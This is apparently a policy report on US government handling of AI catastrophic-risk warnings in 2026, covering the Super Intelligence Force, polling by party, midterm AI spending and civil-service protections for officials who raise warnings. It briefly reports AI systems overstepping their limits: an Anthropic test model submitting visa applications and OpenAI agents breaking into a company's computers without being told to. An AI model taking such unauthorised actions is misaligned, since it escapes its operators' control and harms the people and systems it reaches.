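That day he also signed the order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official writing. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order has no penalty or enforcement provision and keeps the existing legal definition. A month later, according to *एआई की जगह ‘सुपर इंटेलिजेंस’* in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, researchers at the Pentagon and the national laboratories were still saying "AI" in interviews and meetings, then hesitantly correcting themselves. Hegseth had also used the old term by mistake. Government staff were therefore careful about their wording after the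 president's order, but this is not evidence that they also withheld their opinions about risk, which would have been a much bigger concession.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer, has no background in the technology industry. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He has called AI both an opportunity and a threat, as Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reported.

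The other leaders are Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members. Bessent was included despite the worries an industry source attributed to him.

At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report's three subjects are "model control and accountability", cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The first case, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

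Officials now had authority from a White House body to study the control of AI models. But Sacks, who co-chairs the council writing the report, had dismissed Coxon's warning as a media operation "designed to scare the public". Michael, whose office had apparently posted the slogan about effective altruism, was to build the system through which companies report dangerous incidents. An official with bad news to report would probably consider both facts, though neither means that Sacks or Michael would suppress it.

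CAISI, which had been testing models for the government, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test reports, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

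In October the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November AP reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to Trump would bring the centre more influence and money. Either outcome is possible, but without public test reports outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

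### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Within days, Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (RadarOnline, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). On 28 November he was still complaining about a Fox News presenter who said "artificial intelligence" (RadarOnline, *Trump Renews War on 'Artificial Intelligence'*, 2026). His failure to soften after the election suggests that he may not have been dismissing the warnings mainly to win it.

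Two days after the election, the Justice Department announced its own task force to deal with misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and companies. The task force would also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department had drawn up the plan on 13 October, so the election result did not prompt it. On 12 November, the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other vital services to report AI-powered attacks.

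On 3 December the Force met the six companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House then announced the agreed dates. This report counts the Force's own deadline from its October meeting.

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for introducing internal controls.
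- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls, and a board committee should meet to review compliance.
- By about 12 February 2027, the Force's 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role run out.

The controls must "monitor the alignment of models" so that the models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". In the 2025 Action Plan, the White House had applied the word "alignment" to AI models only when it discussed Chinese propaganda. It now used the word much as safety researchers do, for American models that might do things nobody wanted.

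### What became safe to discuss

Cyber risk became an acceptable subject during 2026, and loss of control was not entirely excluded. By December, the Force had commissioned work on model control and the White House was asking companies to monitor alignment. Both efforts concern what an AI system does by itself.

Officials could discuss what AI systems had already done, and what criminals or adversaries might do with them. They could also discuss an AI agent that acted without permission, if they treated it as a security incident for which a company was responsible. It was risky to forecast that more capable systems might take over or kill large numbers of people, and any connection with effective altruism made it riskier.

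The difference in available evidence can explain part of this division without partisanship. Investigators can examine a hacked company's logs and losses, but they have no such evidence for an extinction that has not happened. A careful government would therefore reasonably spend more time on hacking.

But governments also plan for disasters that have never happened. Sanger and Volz recall that after the attacks of September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the government to act on even a remote chance that al-Qaeda would acquire a nuclear weapon. The comparison is loose, because Cheney had a known enemy and a recent attack in mind, but it suggests that security officials do not usually come under suspicion for taking an unlikely catastrophe seriously. Lack of evidence also cannot explain why the president called the AI warnings a hoax, or why a Pentagon office contrasted effective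 altruism with Americanism.

The test in September was loyalty to Trump and the country more than party membership. Musk had stayed close to Trump, but a career official has no such friendship to rely on.

### How officials could read opposite signals

Between 14 September and 15 October, the president called an AI takeover a hoax, and then a body reporting to him commissioned work on controlling AI models. An official who saw both could have resolved the contradiction in several ways.

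Formal instructions alone suggested that the subject was open. The Force had a charter and a deadline, and Trump's posts did not order civil servants to do anything. But a president who dislikes an official's work can act on that dislike without issuing an order, so a cautious official would have given the posts more weight.

The answer also depended on the office. A Treasury analyst worried about AI agents attacking banks worked for an apparently sympathetic secretary, while an analyst under Michael had seen the slogan about effective altruism. Both might have hesitated to propose something new. Garcia told Sanger and Volz, "There is a fear of getting ahead of the president." He was describing policymakers and had left government before the September campaign, so his remark does not establish that technical staff were withholding test results.

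Written warnings also stayed on file after the White House changed its position. An official who wrote a memo in May recommending compulsory safety tests would have been agreeing with what Hassett was saying on television. By September, the same memo would have put the official closer to Amodei's position than to the president's.

The safest response for officials was probably to describe an incident precisely, name the company responsible and leave out any implications for future models. This is an inference from the signals, since no official has publicly described making that choice. The Force was meanwhile considering how infrastructure companies could report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Government staff seem to have felt less secure about speaking. Two former officials told AP about CAISSI's new reporting arrangement but asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions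 for people still working there, even though they were discussing a chain of command rather than warning of human extinction.

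## How closely concern about AI follows party lines

When Trump called an AI takeover a hoax in September 2026, he was at odds with many Republican voters. In a poll that month, most Republicans and most Democrats wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Voters differ more by party on regulation than on the dangers of AI, and each party in Congress has members on both sides. Party is therefore a weak guide to a person's views on catastrophic risk, although it may have become a better one during 2026.

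### Voters' fears and their support for rules

Surveys about AI are easy to misread. Respondents who say they are "concerned" about AI may be thinking of jobs or privacy, and those who fear a catastrophe may not trust the government to prevent one. The table below therefore separates expected harm from support for regulation.

Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues ran a nationally representative poll in April 2025 (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025). Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) uses a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults from that June. YouGov (2026) polled Americans for The Economist around the end of May 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults from June and July. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose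 more data centers* reports that ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October.

| Subject | Answer | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harm | AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| Harm | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
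| Harm | AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Harm | AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Harm | High risk of human extinction from AI | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Regulation | Government should strictly regulate AI | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | 54% | 12 |
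| Regulation | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Regulation | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 80% | 54% | 26 |

Three of these polls asked about both harm and regulation, and in each the parties differed more on regulation. The Annenberg gap on harm may be due to chance, since a rough calculation suggests that sampling alone could produce a difference of seven or eight points. The 22-point gap on regulation is far too large to be explained that way. Yet a majority of Republicans wanted more regulation in both 2026 polls.

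Some of the gap on regulation may come from opinions of Trump. Annenberg's pollsters asked whether the government "has done" too little, too much or about the right amount, so Democrats who dislike Trump could criticise him by answering "too little". Eichen and colleagues asked whether the government should regulate AI strictly, which does not require judging anyone's record, and the gap was smaller. Trust also seems to depend on who is in charge. In a separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, against 36% of Democrats. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats.

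Eichen and colleagues concluded that Democrats and Republicans were "of one mind" on regulation, because majorities of both supported strict rules. That phrase is too strong given the 12-point gap between the parties. They also found that party had no significant effect once they controlled for race, education, income, ideology and other characteristics. But most conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats, so controlling for ideology also removes much of the difference between the parties. Colleagues who guess how an official votes don't control for these characteristics.

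Even with the October gap, fear of extinction is a weak clue to a person's party. If there were equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, guessing that everyone who saw a high risk of extinction was a Democrat would be right about five times in eight, compared with four in eight for a coin toss.

Party is a better predictor of whether people like AI at all. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters around the start of March 2026, 33% of Republicans felt positive about AI and 33% felt negative, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). Among Democrats, 20% felt positive and 56% felt negative. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that in April, 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably.

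This division seems to be new. The Washington Times (2026) reported on an Axios Harris poll in which the two parties had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but Democrats had almost no favourable opinion of them two years later. Gallup (2026) found that only 35% of Republicans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 41% the year before, though this was still a higher share than in any other political group. A Democrat who dislikes AI because its billionaires support Trump may not believe that it could kill anyone.

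### Whether voters follow their leaders

Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI in daily life when Biden was president. According to Anderson and Bishop, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell nine points between 2023 and 2025. Supporters of each party may worry more about a technology when the other party is in charge of it. That cannot be the only cause, because Democrats' concern rose most steeply under Biden. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is another likely cause.

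The parties may have moved apart again in autumn 2026. In YouGov's poll at the start of the summer, they differed by five points on whether AI was advancing too quickly. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said it was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Trump campaigned against the warnings that month, and *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* cites research suggesting that people take their views on polarised issues from politicians in their own party.

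The comparison is weak because the two pollsters used different methods. The results on extinction are also hard to compare. In March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. That nine-point gap is smaller than October's, but the March question was not specifically about AI.

Some evidence also counts against a sudden split. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, days after the "hoax" posts. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and opinions about AI did not "closely follow age or partisanship", according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including majorities in both parties, called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. This is much the same worry as loss of control.

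### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

The partisan gap can also shrink, as it did among local politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, halving the gap from 32 points to 16.

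Officials of both parties had similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits but differed more over what to do about them. Jacobson and colleagues found the same pattern among state legislators, whom they surveyed at about the same time. The share of officials who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

These results are dated, because the second survey ended before Biden signed his AI order, and so before most of the events that made catastrophic risk a partisan issue. Many of the officials also had no settled opinion, since 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. But the surveys still suggest that when AI improves suddenly, Republicans can move towards regulation faster than Democrats.

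### Republicans for and against controls

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Eichen and colleagues report that 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, whose populist movement distrusts large technology companies, had also opposed it. A Republican could oppose the ban to defend states' powers or to keep laws that protect children, so the vote does not show that 99 senators feared a catastrophe.

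Other Republicans have proposed controls aimed at catastrophic risk itself. Josh Hawley worked with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in 2023 on a proposal to license AI developers, and again in 2025 on a bill to have the Energy Department evaluate advanced models for dangers that included loss of control. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah has introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks, according to a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit. John Thune, the Senate majority leader since 2025, worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in 2023 on a milder bill, under which companies would have certified for themselves that their riskiest systems met federal standards.

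The Republicans who dismiss the warnings make two main arguments, one about past false alarms and the other about China. Trump made the first in an NBC interview in February 2026. According to Newsmax, he said people had once predicted that "robots are gonna kill jobs. Everything's gonna kill jobs", and added, "And you end up, if you're smart, doing great." He was talking about unemployment, and the history of automation partly supports his argument, because workers who lost jobs to earlier machines often found others. That history is less relevant to the risk of losing control of AI, because no earlier machine broke into a company's computers without anyone telling it to, as OpenAI's agents did that July.

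Senator Cruz's remark that he would rather killer robots were American is a blunt form of the argument that competition with China justifies rapid AI development. Many voters accept part of this argument. Most people in the CBS News survey thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to rate that competition as highly important. But in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and a majority in every group preferred the careful approach.

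### Democrats and the industry

Democratic leaders were slow to oppose the administration. In December 2025, when Republicans were again trying to block state AI laws, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided taking a position. He said the question "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, 56% of Democrats wanted their leaders to fight the Republican effort. Demand Progress was campaigning against that effort, so it had an interest in that result. The poll also found that 74% of Republicans thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

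Some Democrats are close to the industry's position. Jimmy Panetta of California, whose father Leon supported Anthropic in court, received nearly $600,000 in support from a network that opposes strict regulation. He said he had concerns about AI but stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". Ben McAdams of Utah was also one of the network's main beneficiaries, but he called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids".

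In November, Democratic Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his election-night victory speech, "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." He was attacking the rich as much as describing a danger. If more Democrats talk this way, Republicans may more readily see any mention of extinction as a Democratic slogan.

### What the AI money bought in the midterms

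Two networks of political funds fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms, and each supported Democrats and Republicans. Public First, whose donors include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, wants stricter rules. Leading the Future, backed by Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. The figures in this table are from NDTV Profit, which relied on Public First's own count of its spending.

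| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates elected | 10 | 41 |

Leading the Future's better record is not a sign that voters agreed with it, because many of its candidates had safe seats, many had little record on AI, and two of its races were still undecided at the time of the count. Sledge (2026) found from federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. He and the observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

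The most expensive fight was between Democrats. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, ran in a June primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, according to NDTV Profit. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost, but the victory also hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI employees protested and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation.

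Supporters of AI regulation who won elections had not always campaigned on catastrophe. Public First could celebrate the election of Scott Wiener, who sponsored California's vetoed bill on catastrophic risk, and of Manny Rutinel of Colorado. But the Colorado law that Rutinel helped write, which Trump attacked in December 2025, covers algorithmic discrimination.

Campaign spending did not reliably win politicians' agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed. It also spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina.

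### Data centres and the national swing

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes Democratic victories partly to anger over data centres. But that anger is mostly about having a large industrial building nearby. Earlier in the year, CBS News found that people blamed data centres for harming the environment and using up resources.

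In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to data centres rose without a clear change in wider fears about AI. Between spring and summer 2026, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. Most of the same people took part both times, so a change in respondents is unlikely to explain the difference.

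Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good also opposed data centres in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and most voters who opposed them chose Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed them but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

Democrats also benefited from a strong national swing. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump in which voters punished his party for the economy, and most also disapproved of his tariffs and of military action against Iran. *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (WHYY, 2026) reports that about seven in ten voters under 30 chose the Democratic House candidate, according to the AP Voter Poll of more than 100,000 people. Young people are also the most likely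 to think AI is bad for society, but about six in ten young voters gave opposition to Trump as a reason for their vote.

A poll of 3,008 registered voters at the start of the summer provides the best evidence against crediting fear of catastrophe. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The break-ins and the September warnings came later and may have raised the 6% figure. Even so, a candidate campaigning only on extinction would have started with very few voters.

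The new Congress may not pass much AI regulation in any case. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 56, so they may need four Republican votes, and then Trump's signature.

### The opinions that matter to an official

The American public is only mildly divided over the dangers of AI, but the president and some of his advisers treat warnings about them as a sign of disloyalty. Career officials work for those advisers and other presidential appointees, not for the average Republican voter. A president also has more reason to listen to his firmest supporters than to the Republicans who doubt him. About six in ten Republicans identify with the MAGA movement. In the October poll, 80% of these MAGA Republicans approved of how Trump was handling AI, while 49% of other Republicans approved and 50% disapproved.

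An official could truthfully tell a sceptical superior that most Republicans want AI kept under human control. That might help with an appointee who has to worry about elections, but the same people would still write the official's evaluation. The Democratic victory could even make it harder to give a warning. If a committee led by Democrats asks the official to testify about loss of control and welcomes the answer, the White House may take that as proof that the official sides with the Democrats.

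## What officials and officers can lose under each administration

No federal official is confirmed to have lost a job for warning about losing control of AI. But a White House that distrusted such an official could act in several ways, and how easily would depend on whether the person was a career official, an appointee or a military officer. President Trump has made it easier to remove senior career officials. In 2025 his administration also dismissed intelligence leaders after their agencies contradicted him.

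### Career officials

Federal agencies can dismiss most of the government's roughly 2 million employees only for reasons such as misconduct or poor performance, according to WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026). In a typical misconduct case, the agency must give the employee 30 days' notice, hear a reply and explain its decision in writing. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a quasi-judicial agency. Writing that people may lose control of an AI model would not normally count as misconduct, so an agency would struggle to dismiss a government scientist openly for it.

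New employees have much less protection. Agencies can usually dismiss them without that procedure during their first year, or first two years in some posts. Since Trump changed the rules in April 2025, they also lose their jobs when this probation ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them would serve the public interest. A manager who has doubts about a newcomer can therefore let the appointment lapse.

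Managers can also move established officials to other work. An official moved off AI work at the same grade and pay generally can't appeal the transfer to the Board. Outsiders can't easily tell why an official was moved. When the administration planned in October 2026 to bring three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, Reuters reported. The move might be a promotion for those three, but a manager could use the same power to take someone off a project.

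### Schedule Policy/Career

Schedule Policy/Career is a federal job category that removes most dismissal protections from career officials in posts that influence policy. Trump created it in 2020 as "Schedule F", and Biden cancelled it before it took effect. The Office of Personnel Management (2026) published a new rule in February that took effect on 9 March. The rule is meant to let agencies quickly remove officials who perform badly, misbehave or are "intentionally subverting Presidential directives".

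On 3 June Trump signed an order placing about 8,000 posts in Schedule Policy/Career, far fewer than the 50,000 the personnel office had estimated. There were already about 4,000 political appointees, so the order roughly tripled the number of people the government could dismiss without giving a reason. About 97% of the posts are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*. An administration official told reporters there were no plans to add more, but WXXI News wrote that the administration had not ruled it out.

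FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* reported that the list includes chief information officers, their deputies, and other jobs involving cybersecurity and AI. Most engineers who test models are probably too junior to be on it. But the head of a policy office, who decides whether to send an engineer's warning to an agency's leaders, may well be.

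Scott Kupor, the personnel office's director, defended the change by arguing that voters elect the president, so the people who carry out policy must be willing to follow his lawful directives. He also promised no loyalty tests. Trump's order forbids dismissals based on political affiliation, and agencies must still fill these posts through the usual career hiring process.

These assurances are weak because an agency that doesn't have to give a reason for a dismissal can easily hide a bad one. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that officials in such posts fall outside the law against "prohibited personnel practices", which include retaliation against whistleblowers. The Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal agency, investigates complaints about these practices from other officials. The Office of Personnel Management's *OPM Finalizes Schedule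 Policy/Career Rule to Strengthen Accountability* (2026) says that agencies will enforce the prohibitions for their own officials in the new category. An official who thinks her department dismissed her for raising a warning would therefore have to complain to that department.

Unions and advocacy groups are challenging the category in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump* describes a case in Maryland, and its *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* describes one in Washington. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 June, extended the Washington challenge to Trump's new order. As of early December, neither court appeared to have ruled on whether the category was lawful.

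Much may depend on what counts as a "policy-influencing" job. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration includes work such as "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" policy proposals that are not yet public, which could cover many federal jobs in Washington. Since 2024, courts have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but it is uncertain how that applies to a president's reading.

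The administration has also dismissed some career employees by relying directly on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman rejected that justification in a case brought by Maurene Comey, a former federal prosecutor, writing that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). Chuzi (2026), in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*, argues that this ruling and another like it should help career employees who received similar dismissal letters, some of whom he represents.

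A federal appeals court has meanwhile agreed to have all its judges hear *Jackler v. Merit Systems Protection Board*, which concerns the same kind of dismissal. In *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason*, Candela (2026), whose organisation has filed a brief supporting the employees, calls it perhaps the most important case for federal employees since 1883. She is right about the stakes, because if the employees lose, the president could claim the power to dismiss career officials who are not among the 8,000.

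None of these rules is specific to Republicans. Unless the courts or Congress intervene, the next Democratic president will inherit them and could use them against an official whose doubts about AI risk sounded like loyalty to Trump.

### Appointees, applicants and temporary experts

A president can remove political appointees at any time. Until recently, Congress protected members of commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal during their fixed terms. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, as Proskauer's *End Of The Line* (2026) explains. A commissioner who repeated Lina Khan's estimate of the odds that AI will wipe out humanity could now lose the job for it. The same reasoning probably allows a president to remove members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears career officials' appeals.

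Appointees, including senior technology advisers, can also be vulnerable to outsiders who question their loyalty. In April 2025 Trump dismissed several National Security Council staff after Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, met him and criticised some of them. Those dismissed included David Feith, the senior director for technology and national security. Trump said that Loomer sometimes made recommendations but denied that she was responsible for the dismissals. Nobody has established that Feith's views on AI contributed to his dismissal.

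Political questions also reached applicants for career jobs. Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications* reported that more than 70,000 job postings asked applicants to name one or two of Trump's executive orders or policies that were significant to them and explain how they would help carry them out. One union member testified that she feared an honest answer would hurt her application. In September 2026, a judge stopped agencies from asking the question but did not stop them from considering the answers they already had, according to Wagner (2026) in *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*. Someone applying to test AI models could hardly have written frankly about the 2025 order on AI "dominance" without thinking about how it would sound.

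Agencies often hire technical experts for a fixed term or borrow them from universities, and can decline to renew the appointment when it ends. Legal 500's *West Point Prof's Suit Tests Public Employee Speech Limits* (2026) describes a lawsuit over climate science by Adam Kalkstein, who taught at the US Military Academy for more than 17 years. He says the academy told him in May 2025 that it was eliminating his post and let him stay only if he gave up tenure for a term appointment. That autumn he objected to an order to remove human causes of climate change from courses, though he complied. The academy later declined to renew his employment.

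These are Kalkstein's allegations, and no court has yet ruled on whether they are true. If they are, he lost nothing immediately by objecting, but he had already lost the tenure that would have made him hard to dismiss. An AI specialist on a two-year appointment starts without that protection.

### What happened at AISI and CAISI

AISI's staff were vulnerable in February 2025 mainly because they were new. The institute was little more than a year old, so most of them were still on probation when the administration began dismissing probationary employees across the government. Axios reported that the planned dismissals at NIST, AISI's parent agency, would affect hundreds of people, including more than half of those working on a programme to bring semiconductor factories to the United States. The semiconductor staff had not been accused of being "doomers", so the threat to AISI is weak evidence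 that the administration was hostile to AI safety work.

Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, had announced earlier that month that she was leaving. She had served in the Biden White House, and such directors often leave when a new president takes office. She did not publicly say that anyone had forced her out.

It is unclear how many AISI employees eventually lost their jobs. The institute survived under its new name, and the wider dismissals were soon challenged in court. On 1 April 2025, a federal judge in Maryland ordered 20 agencies to undo their dismissals of probationary employees, but an appeals court suspended the order eight days later, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Mass Firings of Probationary Employees, Maryland v. U.S. Dept of Agriculture*. In September, a judge in California ruled that the personnel office had unlawfully directed agencies to dismiss thousands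 of recent hires, but he did not order the government to take them back, Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025) reported. A court victory may therefore come too late to help a new employee.

The case of Collin Burns, in April 2026, comes closer to a penalty for being associated with AI safety. The Commerce Department chose Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Published accounts agree that he was out within days but differ on how and why.

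- A Commerce official said the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still going through the hiring process, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.
- The department hired him and then fired him, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).
- The White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarised.

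Burns lost the post, but the government has not confirmed that Anthropic was the reason. The timing makes the Post's account plausible. If that account is right, the White House objected to his former employer, which was suing the government, and not to anything he had said about catastrophe. None of these accounts mentions effective altruism. The Commerce Department had been willing to appoint him, so his background did not trouble everyone in the administration.

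His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July 2026, as the Commerce Department confirmed to Curi and Caputo. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. NDTV noted that the White House had just left CAISI out of a new programme on AI and cybersecurity, which may have made the job less attractive. There is no good evidence that Fall's views on AI risk contributed to his resignation.

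### Officers and intelligence leaders

A military officer can lose her career without anyone dismissing her. Superiors write regular performance reports, and boards of more senior officers use them to decide whom to promote. At several ranks, an officer passed over twice must usually leave or retire. Since most reports are full of praise, a superior who dislikes an officer's warnings can hurt her chances of promotion by writing a slightly less favorable one, and she would find it very hard to prove that the warnings were the reason.

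The most senior officers are more directly exposed. Three- and four-star generals and admirals hold their rank because of their post. The president must nominate them for that post, and the Senate must confirm them. If the president removes them and does not nominate them for another post, they normally retire.

The Trump administration removed several intelligence leaders in 2025. None of these cases concerned AI risk, but they are the closest comparison for an official who gives an unwelcome assessment.

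In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, dismissed Mike Collins and Maria Langan-Riekhof, who led the National Intelligence Council. In April the council had concluded that Venezuela's government probably did not direct the gang Tren de Aragua. Trump had claimed that it did, to justify deporting people under a wartime law. Gabbard's office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, and officials accused Collins of political bias. Democrats replied that Gabbard herself was politicizing it. Their case became stronger when emails showed that Joe Kent, her acting chief of staff, had asked analysts to rewrite the assessment so that nobody could use it against her or the president.

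Three months later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In June the agency had produced an early assessment that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while Trump insisted that the sites were "obliterated". The official reason for the removal was a "loss of confidence". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accused Trump of treating intelligence as a test of loyalty. But Hegseth could also have been angry that the assessment had leaked to journalists, or that the agency had marked it as low confidence.

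No unwelcome assessment preceded General Timothy Haugh's dismissal from the National Security Agency in April 2025. Loomer had accused him of disloyalty and claimed credit when he lost the job. The Pentagon thanked him for his service but gave no reason. It reassigned his civilian deputy, Wendy Noble, at the same time.

Kent's emails and the short interval make the Venezuelan case the best evidence that contradicting the president could end a career. Kruse's case is weaker evidence of the same thing. Both assessments undercut something Trump had said publicly and wanted people to believe. By that measure, a report in spring 2025 that AI might escape human control would have been less provocative, since he had said little about the subject. After he called an AI takeover a "hoax" in September 2026, the same report would have contradicted him directly.

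### Clearances, access and later jobs

Officials need a security clearance for much of the government's work on dangerous AI, including classified testing. Losing a clearance can end a career as surely as being fired, but officials have less legal protection against it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the substance of a decision to deny a clearance. Officials can complain to an inspector general that an agency used a clearance decision to retaliate, but that is slower and less certain than an appeal to the board.

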